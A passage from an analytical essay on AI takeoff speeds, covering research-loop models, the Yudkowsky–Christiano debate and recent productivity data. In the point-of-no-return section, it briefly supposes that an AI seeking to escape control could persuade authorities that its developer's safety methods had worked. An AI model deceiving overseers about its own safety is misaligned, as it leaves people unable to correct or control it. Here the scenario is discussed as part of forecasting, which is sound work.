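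| Scenario | Useless hypotheses per real one | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start | 0 | 22 | 12 | 1.8× |
| 70% known at the start | 3 | 98 | 13 | 7.5× |
| Digital, 10% known | 9 | 90 | 11 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with approvals | 9 | 146 | 52 | 2.8× |
| Physical, 10% known | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with approvals | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

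The advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer. If a fraction q of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking one is β + (1 − β) × q. When q is 50%, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 95% of its picks and the ordinary one on 55%, a ratio of 1.7. When q is 5%, the rates are 90.5% and 14.5%, and the ratio is 6.2. As q approaches zero, the ratio approaches 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9.

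Superintelligence therefore helps most in a large, noisy search, but the search may still be slow. In the physical setting, the superintelligent agent is almost nine times as fast as the ordinary one, yet it needs 979 units of time, over ten times what the ordinary agent needs in the digital setting.

The ninefold ceiling follows from the two values of β, so it isn't an estimate of how far a real superintelligence would outperform people. The advantage in the physical setting is 82-fold against an agent that picks almost entirely at random. The fixed length of a test is also an assumption. A better scientist might invent an instrument that speeds up every later test, and Luuk accepts that the simulation leaves this out. Running many tests at once would help too, though Luuk replies that this doesn't shorten any single test, and that later experiments often depend on the results of earlier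 ones.

The simulation does not model calendar time, but Luuk expects major physical breakthroughs to keep taking months or years. The argument is weakest for purely digital work, where tests can run as fast as computers allow. AI research is mostly digital, although its experiments need a lot of computing power.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that even AI research will see an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement would speed up research enough to produce the next one at the same pace, without needing increasing amounts of money and computing power from outside. Naam thinks diminishing returns at every step prevent this, even if AI does all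 the research.

Naam's most striking figures come from OpenAI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the October follow-up to his essay, he notes that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens per researcher went with about 7% more experiments.

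*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) lists Naam's other main points: that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, that faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing power, and that there is no sign yet of progress accelerating.

The October essay extends the argument to large groups of AI agents working in parallel. Naam finds that adding agents solves many problems sooner but doesn't make it possible to solve much harder ones. But OpenAI recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and the introduction to Naam's follow-up mentions that many people credit a large swarm of agents with the solution.

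The figure for experiments is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI couldn't have run 124 times as many experiments without far more computing power, and its researchers may have used AI to choose better experiments or learn more from each one. After Naam's essay came out, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, which makes his point about acceleration harder to defend.

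Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reaches the opposite conclusion based on AI's recent record in mathematics. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Naam gives no date for superintelligence, but he thinks AI will improve "incredibly" fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. If he is right, AI capability will have no steep final stretch, but it could still grow at a rapid exponential rate. His argument supports a change spread over decades only if adoption is slow or weak links persist.

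### What the middle years would look like

If change stays spread out over decades, the middle years of the takeoff are the busiest, with people in many industries reorganizing their work at once, though hospitals might be twenty years behind software firms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. In the simulations of automated research, by contrast, the pace of progress has already doubled by the middle of the takeoff, and each later doubling comes sooner.

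Growth would hardly change even as machines took over most tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have already taken over most tasks in American private business without growth speeding up. By their count, machines did 33% of these tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

As automated work became cheap, households and governments would spend a larger share of their money on work people still did, such as care, building repairs and teaching. The people who did this work would keep much of the income. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, the share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital eventually rises to 100% if machines take over every task, but falls toward zero if people keep a few percent of tasks forever. In the intermediate case, it stays near 36%.

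But slow growth in the middle years wouldn't rule out a late burst. With a σ of 0.3, an economy in which 90% of tasks had become free would be only 2.7 times as large as before, whether or not machines were about to take over the rest. A better test is whether machines keep taking over the tasks that people still do, and whether each new AI capability reaches ordinary firms sooner than the last.

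Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't keep AI companies from changing quickly, because they face fewer of these delays when they use their own systems. Their research could speed up for years while hospitals, builders and governments adopted AI about as slowly as factories once adopted the electric motor.

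## The view that laboratories change early and the economy late

Some people expect AI capability and the pace of AI research to climb gradually for years while world output keeps growing at close to its usual rate. Output would then change very quickly, so most of the economic change would come late in the takeoff.

People who compare AI with electricity also expect the economy to lag, but they expect its eventual change to be gradual. On the view described here, laboratories use the years of lag to build systems so capable that the ordinary delays stop mattering. Something irreversible might also happen during those years.

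### The point of no return

In 2020, several years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters paid too much attention to world output. He thought they should ask about the point of no return, the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That day could come when a company deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. In practice, he expected people's influence to shrink gradually, with no single date.

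AI capabilities would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the two might depend on different capabilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the capabilities and delays should match.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. Automating much of the world's work requires AI that costs less than the people it replaces, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant strategist. Speeding up the world economy also means designing products, building factories and breaking into markets that established firms defend. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system that wanted to escape control might need even less time, because it might only have to persuade the authorities that its developer's safety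 methods had worked, when many respected people already thought so.

Some of his other scenarios involve no scheming AI. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves, so little of the benefit would reach the market. AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do about AI.

Kokotajlo pointed to European colonization as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output appeared to be on its old trend, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. On his figures, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the growth of world population doubled from 0.09% to 0.18%. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported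 him less than he had thought. Still, growth of 0.18% a year would have been hard to recognize as the start of an acceleration, since medieval growth varied between about −0.2% and 0.5% in the estimates of world output that Kokotajlo used.

He also described a future in which Christiano's test errs in the opposite direction. A government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to neutralize its opponents quickly. Output then doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow even though people have very little time to react.

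Kokotajlo preferred to judge a takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return. He asked whether smaller failures would give warning, whether many people would be worried, how varied the leading AI systems would be, whether many projects would share the lead, and how strange the world would already be. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they bear more directly on whether people could still steer events.

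His argument shows that AI can become dangerous without a matching rise in economic growth. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is, because it lists many possible scenarios without establishing the probability of any of them. Christiano remained unconvinced because he expected developers to turn AI into products much faster than earlier technologies had been, so even a system replaced after only months would have time to raise output.

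### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky gave a starker version in his published 2021 exchange with Christiano. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead", so annual growth never reaches 30% or 3,000%.

He thought the need for permission limited the economy more than a lack of ingenuity did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but companies then spent years getting approval to sell it. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and AI that could build houses would face the same laws that stop people from building them. In one of his examples, a company has the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it. He expected AI to have almost no effect on economic output until a system could bypass the bureaucracy altogether.

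Christiano agreed that some places would refuse to build things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as things AI could improve. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's story.

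Ordinary growth today is therefore poor evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since Christiano could also expect it at this stage. A year of 10% growth would count against Yudkowsky, but the absence of such a year could count decisively in his favor only at the very end, as both men noticed when they tried to arrange a bet. Christiano also conceded that takeoff could be sudden without any jump in technology if people refused for years to let AI speed up AI research, then changed their minds once AI was already very capable.

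### One job first

Yudkowsky's explanation depends on regulators. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka (2025) offers another, based on the priorities of AI companies. Paleka argues that every company that seriously wants to win the race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that automating anything else is useful mainly for raising money. Research tasks get constant attention, so companies make the available improvements as soon as they can, and automation advances fairly steadily. Teaching and fiction get much less attention, so companies leave possible improvements unmade.

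Once a company has automated its research, it can use far better tools to automate the jobs it had neglected. A teacher would then experience automation more abruptly than an AI researcher did. Paleka expected that, for a year or two, publicly available models would perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

This view depends on how far AI's skills carry over from one field to another. By Paleka's account, developers trained AI on broad internet data between 2019 and 2023, and it improved at nearly everything, whether or not they intended it to. Since then they have trained it for chosen skills. If training on research tasks again produced broad improvement, teachers and novelists would see the change coming at about the same time as researchers. Companies also need customers, which gives them a reason to automate profitable work outside research before the race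 is over. Even if Paleka is right about capability, schools could take years to adopt what the companies build, so an abrupt change in what AI can do for teachers needn't produce an abrupt change in output.

### How steady growth in AI produces a sudden doubling

Output can also rise suddenly when neither regulators nor AI companies hold anything back. In the earlier example of AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, AI output triples every year, and the takeoff narrowly passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

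The result is sensitive to the growth rate. Let AI output be a times human output, let it grow by a factor of g each year, and let human output grow by 3% a year. The total at least doubles over the coming year if

1.03 + g × a ≥ 2 × (1 + a)

which means that a has to be at least 0.97/(g − 2). The table shows what has happened by the time this first one-year doubling begins.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output | Years since that share was 1% | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Four-year doubling first? |
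|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 5.9 | 3.1-fold | Yes |
| 3-fold | 97% | 4.3 | 2.2-fold | Yes |
| 3.5-fold | 65% | 3.4 | 1.8-fold | No |
| 4-fold | 49% | 2.9 | 1.7-fold | No |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.1 | 1.3-fold | No |

There is no four-year doubling when AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output doubles each year or grows more slowly, total output never doubles within a year. In the tenfold case, ordinary growth in human output accounts for nearly half of the small rise in total output before the doubling. The doubling starts 13 months after AI output reaches a hundredth of human output. AI output grows at a constant rate in every row, but the economy seems to jump because people see only the total, and a small part of a total can grow very fast for years without changing it much.

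Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year in 2023. He raised his chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from about 30% to between 40% and 50%. But most of that probability was on futures close to the boundary, where a slightly different growth rate would have made the takeoff slow. He put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%.

He expected the real economy to change more gradually than the one in the example because AI and people complement each other. A programmer with an AI assistant may produce more than the two would separately, so AI raises output while it is still too weak to replace anyone. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one such complementarity, people's advantage on long tasks, would be enough to make the takeoff clearly slow. The effect fades if AI soon learns to do long tasks too.

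How much the economy changes before superintelligence also depends on when superintelligence arrives. In 2023, Christiano guessed that AI revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. For example, if revenue was $3 billion in 2023 and tripled every year, it would reach $81 billion in 2026, $729 billion in 2028 and $59 trillion in 2032. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions before AI transformed the world. At this rate, it would reach that level in the early 2030s. If superintelligence came in 2028 instead, AI revenue would still be less than 1% of world output.

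### Which goods to count

World output adds up very different things, so its size depends on the prices used to add them. Suppose households spend $100, half on goods AI can make and half on goods it can't. AI then makes the first group 10,000 times cheaper and people buy 10,000 times as much of it, while the price and quantity of the second group stay the same.

At the old prices, the new purchases are worth about $500,000, so output has risen 5,000-fold. At the new prices, the old purchases would have cost about $50 and the new ones cost $100, so output has only doubled. American statisticians use a geometric average of the two methods, which gives a 100-fold rise for a single step of this size. In practice they link many small steps, and the result then depends on the order in which prices and quantities change.

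With the new prices, the measure also hardly depends on how good AI becomes, for the same reason as in Jones's weak-links formula. A tenfold and a 10,000-fold improvement give almost the same figure, though the difference between them could decide whether people still control their future.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the measurement. AI may also raise output in the industries that use it instead of appearing as a product of its own. Flat output data could therefore mean that little has changed, or that much has changed in ways the data capture poorly.

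### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate for the quarter was 3.6%, so one quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% a year since 1947.

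Economists disagree about how much of the improvement in productivity comes from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He relied on revised figures showing that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 while output grew at a healthy pace, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). He thinks the economy is moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". Alex Imas writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he changed his mind in March 2026, when a large upward revision persuaded him that AI gains had begun to appear in the aggregate data.

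Brynjolfsson's phases are part of a theory called the productivity J-curve. When a firm starts using a new technology, its employees spend time learning and reorganizing. Statisticians count those hours as work, but they don't fully count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. If AI follows this curve, measured productivity would lag behind AI's capabilities even in firms that adopted it immediately.

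In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the economist Philip Luck argues that productivity has risen because firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. On his account, hours of work have grown more slowly while output has grown at its old pace, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

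Luck tested both explanations across industries. Growth in hours later slowed the most in the industries that had held on to the most workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where hours slowed or where productivity accelerated. He also cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder, which rose by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity rose by about 2.5%.

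The test across industries is good evidence about the start of the upturn, but its productivity data end in 2024, before AI coding agents were widely used, so it can't rule out a contribution from AI in 2025 and 2026. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, did find faster productivity growth in industries that used more AI, though adoption explained little of the overall change. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the upturn probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

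Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, takes a middle position. According to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he estimated in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, which is less than a tenth of a point a year. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI, while most barely use it and some are losing time to experiments. His best guess is that productivity growth will rise to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

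Even if Brynjolfsson is right and AI caused the entire improvement in 2025, it added about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Output per hour would then double in 26 years instead of 50. By contrast, METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. These figures are consistent with a long lag between the laboratory and the economy, but they can't show whether a sudden rise in output will follow, because a technology that never does much for output would produce the same figures at this stage.

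### Investment, revenue and jobs

Soto and his colleagues judge that the United States is still in a "buildout phase", with rapid investment and rising adoption but no broad change in productivity or jobs.

Building data centers raises output before the AI inside them does any useful work, so it can make AI's economic effect look earlier than it is. In some quarters imported equipment offsets much of the gain, because spending on foreign computers adds to investment but not to American production. The pressure on suppliers is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other inputs have become expensive enough to raise the overall inflation rate. In 2021 Christiano predicted soaring input prices and a huge expansion of chip manufacturing on the way to advanced AI, while Yudkowsky doubted that investment on that scale would come first. The boom so far favors Christiano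 on this point, although the 10% growth he expects has not appeared.

Revenue should rise sooner than productivity, since customers pay for AI before they have finished reorganizing around it. Carollo and his co-authors report that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But software is only about 2% of the economy, so an AI company can grow very fast without much effect on the total. Revenue may also understate what AI is worth to its users, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, competing AI companies may earn far less than the value they create.

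Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found widespread but shallow adoption. The executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. The executives may be noticing real improvements before they appear in the accounts, or overestimating a tool they recently bought.

The effects on employment are small and disputed. Carollo and his colleagues see some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early research in which slower hiring hurts younger workers more than layoffs do. The review in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds even the claims about particular groups premature. Hiring is also an imperfect measure of the lag, because employers can stop recruiting in anticipation of AI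 that doesn't work yet. Brynjolfsson and Luck explain the weak job growth of 2025 differently, so it can't show which of them is right.

### Far more code, slightly more software

Software is the best place to study the lag closely, because programmers adopted AI early, face few regulatory barriers, and record each stage of their work on public websites. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI.

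The tools came in three generations: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three at each stage, from writing code to publishing a finished version.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
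| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain in code is lost before it reaches the product. Demirer and his co-authors attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. At 0.25, Jones's formula implies that making half of all work free would raise final output by only 26%.

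They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra programs were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie.

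*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found a similar contrast in data that run to September 2026. It counted 16.5 million public commits credited to an AI tool that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. After coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages (reusable pieces of software) jumped to 23% on the main registry for the programming language Python and 123% on the one for Rust. Neither figure proves that agents caused the growth, and the commit count partly tracks the popularity of one product, Claude Code, which accounts for 87% of the commits.

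These findings weaken Yudkowsky's explanation of the lag, since the lag appears even where nobody needs a regulator's permission. They better support the weak-links account, which allows a late surge. If AI learned to review code and manage releases as well as it writes code, much more software could reach the public within months. People would take longer to start using the new programs, because better code wouldn't give them more time to try them.

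## Whether each advance makes the next one come sooner

How progress inside AI companies is spread over time depends mostly on how better AI affects AI research. Better AI adds research effort, which brings further improvements sooner. But researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. If effort grows faster than difficulty, each doubling of AI's efficiency comes sooner than the one before, and progress is concentrated toward the end. If difficulty grows faster, progress may surge when AI takes over the research, but the surge fades.

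Both forces are familiar from older technologies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. But chipmaking, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labor to sustain the same rate of progress.

### Doublings that shorten or lengthen

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the balance with an imaginary field where all progress comes from papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months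 to write the next 18. Progress slows because the workforce only doubles each time while the work triples.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into eight months.

The general version uses an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of research labor and δ a constant:

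rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The number λ (lambda) is at most 1. When it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The number β (beta) is above zero and measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

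AI researchers change the exponent. As Ord explains, if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1.

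The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Dividing Jones's original equation by A gives efficiency's growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If labor and efficiency both grow steadily, this rate is constant, so L^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times each time labor doubles. Cumulative labor grows at the same rate as labor in this case, so forecasters can estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes over the research.

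When λ is 1, p equals 2 − 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from Eth and Davidson's illustrative assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | p | Lengths of the first five doublings (days) | Time for ten doublings | Share of the ten doublings in the last tenth of that time |
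|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 4.5 years | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 30 each | 10 months | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 6 months | 17% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 2.7 months | 52% |

Even in the top row, software improves about 30-fold in the first 300 days, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of AI progress in 2025. If r is only slightly above 1, progress doesn't speed up very sharply near the end. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about a tenth less time than the one before.

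The equation also limits how late the progress can fall. Since λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, p is below 2, so each doubling must take at least half as long as the last. This is because doubling the efficiency at most doubles the number of researchers. But Ord points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation describes a "labour explosion". AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, which might strengthen the loop.

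The value of r also affects when the loop can keep progress accelerating. In Davidson's formula for research that people and AI share, AI does a fraction f of the tasks. If the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, research effort grows in proportion to A^f, and the condition becomes f × r > 1. AI then has to do more than 80% of research tasks if r is 1.25, his central estimate, or more than a third if r is 3. Below that threshold, progress can still speed up as companies hire more people, buy more chips or automate more tasks, but the acceleration would not sustain itself if f stayed constant.

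### What past research suggests about r

Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates from Epoch AI, which compared how fast software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
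| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson made the last estimate themselves, and it is very rough. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, about four times the growth rate of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was about 7% a year.

Of these fields, image recognition is the closest to the AI research that companies would automate. The efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, and its 90% range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. That method counts a new student the same as a leading researcher, and it leaves out computing power, which grew enormously over the same period. If some of the progress came from running more experiments, counting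 only people overstates r.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward. Improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompting and software tools around the model, might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Both adjustments are plausible, but neither was measured directly. Without them, r could easily be below 1 based on the most relevant estimate.

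In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden turned these uncertainties into a forecast. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 and assumed that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from software and chips combined, although only software improves in the simulation.

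Progress can be fast for a year even when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. The first year after automation brings about five years' worth of progress, the second a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth. Most of the progress comes right after automation, so someone who saw only the first year could easily mistake it for the start of a runaway loop.

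The size of the initial burst depends on how much work each copy of the AI can do. If each copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Eth and Davidson also describe how governments could keep growth close to exponential. Governments might restrict AI research when progress seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow, much as they tightened and loosened lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each doubling would then take about the same time even if r was naturally above 1.

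### Loops through chips and money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, as well as an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

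Two sectors can accelerate together even when neither could alone. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.8% faster and chip research 0.4% faster, while a 1% improvement in chips makes software research 0.3% faster and chip research 0.5% faster. Growth in a technology speeds up only if the pace of its research rises by more than 1% for each 1% improvement, so growth in each would slow if it relied only on its own advances. But if software improves by 1% while chips improve by 0.76%, software research becomes about 1.03% faster and chip research about 0.78% faster. Both increases are slightly larger than the improvements in the technologies themselves, so both growth rates rise.

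In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors assume that AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, though that is a demanding condition. An r somewhat below 1 for software is therefore less reassuring, since other sectors could make up the difference. But people have to build factories and earn money before these loops can add much, so acceleration that relies on them would probably come later than acceleration from software alone.

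### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as acceleration that needs no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

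They set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort (including computing power) each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the third number is about 6.5, so the condition holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive between the two models, as they reported in a survey, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. For the rise to average 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

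On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs, a much smaller gap than Naam's estimate of a factor of five to ten. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains came over the same 16 points, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which is close to Naam's range.

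A higher r can reverse the result. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only pretraining, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the gain from all AI software is tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's survey implies. But research effort may also be growing faster now, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

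The 9% is also an average, and later points may have helped more than earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those last four was 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

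Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that at first need equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. As in Jones's weak-links formula, even unlimited improvement in that process can only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results it can check easily, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

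Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. A new agent may bring in a large harvest quickly, but its speed is a poor guide to how fast anyone will reach the higher fruit. If each new generation of AI could reach somewhat higher, progress might come in spurts.

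### Experiments that need computing power

A company with a million AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments.

Suppose research effort is (AI labor)^a × (experiments)^(1−a), where a is the weight of labor. If the number of experiments can't grow, the condition for acceleration becomes a × r > 1. Epoch also estimates that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If a is also a third, r has to be above 3, which is higher than most of Eth and Davidson's range.

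Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If doubling software efficiency halves the computing power needed for each experiment, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles, and the condition is again r > 1. If the number of experiments the chips can run grows only as A^0.5, and a is a third, r has to be above 1.5.

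This reply works well for experiments that researchers can run on small models, but it's weaker if they have to test new ideas near the size of the leading models, because those models keep growing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labor can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline version, the two are substitutes. When the paper accounts for the growing size of leading models, they become complements, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. The evidence doesn't yet show which version is right.

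A shortage of experiments would change the timing as well as the total. Suppose r is 3, λ is 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, and let research effort follow a formula in which labor and experiments are poor substitutes:

research effort = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1)

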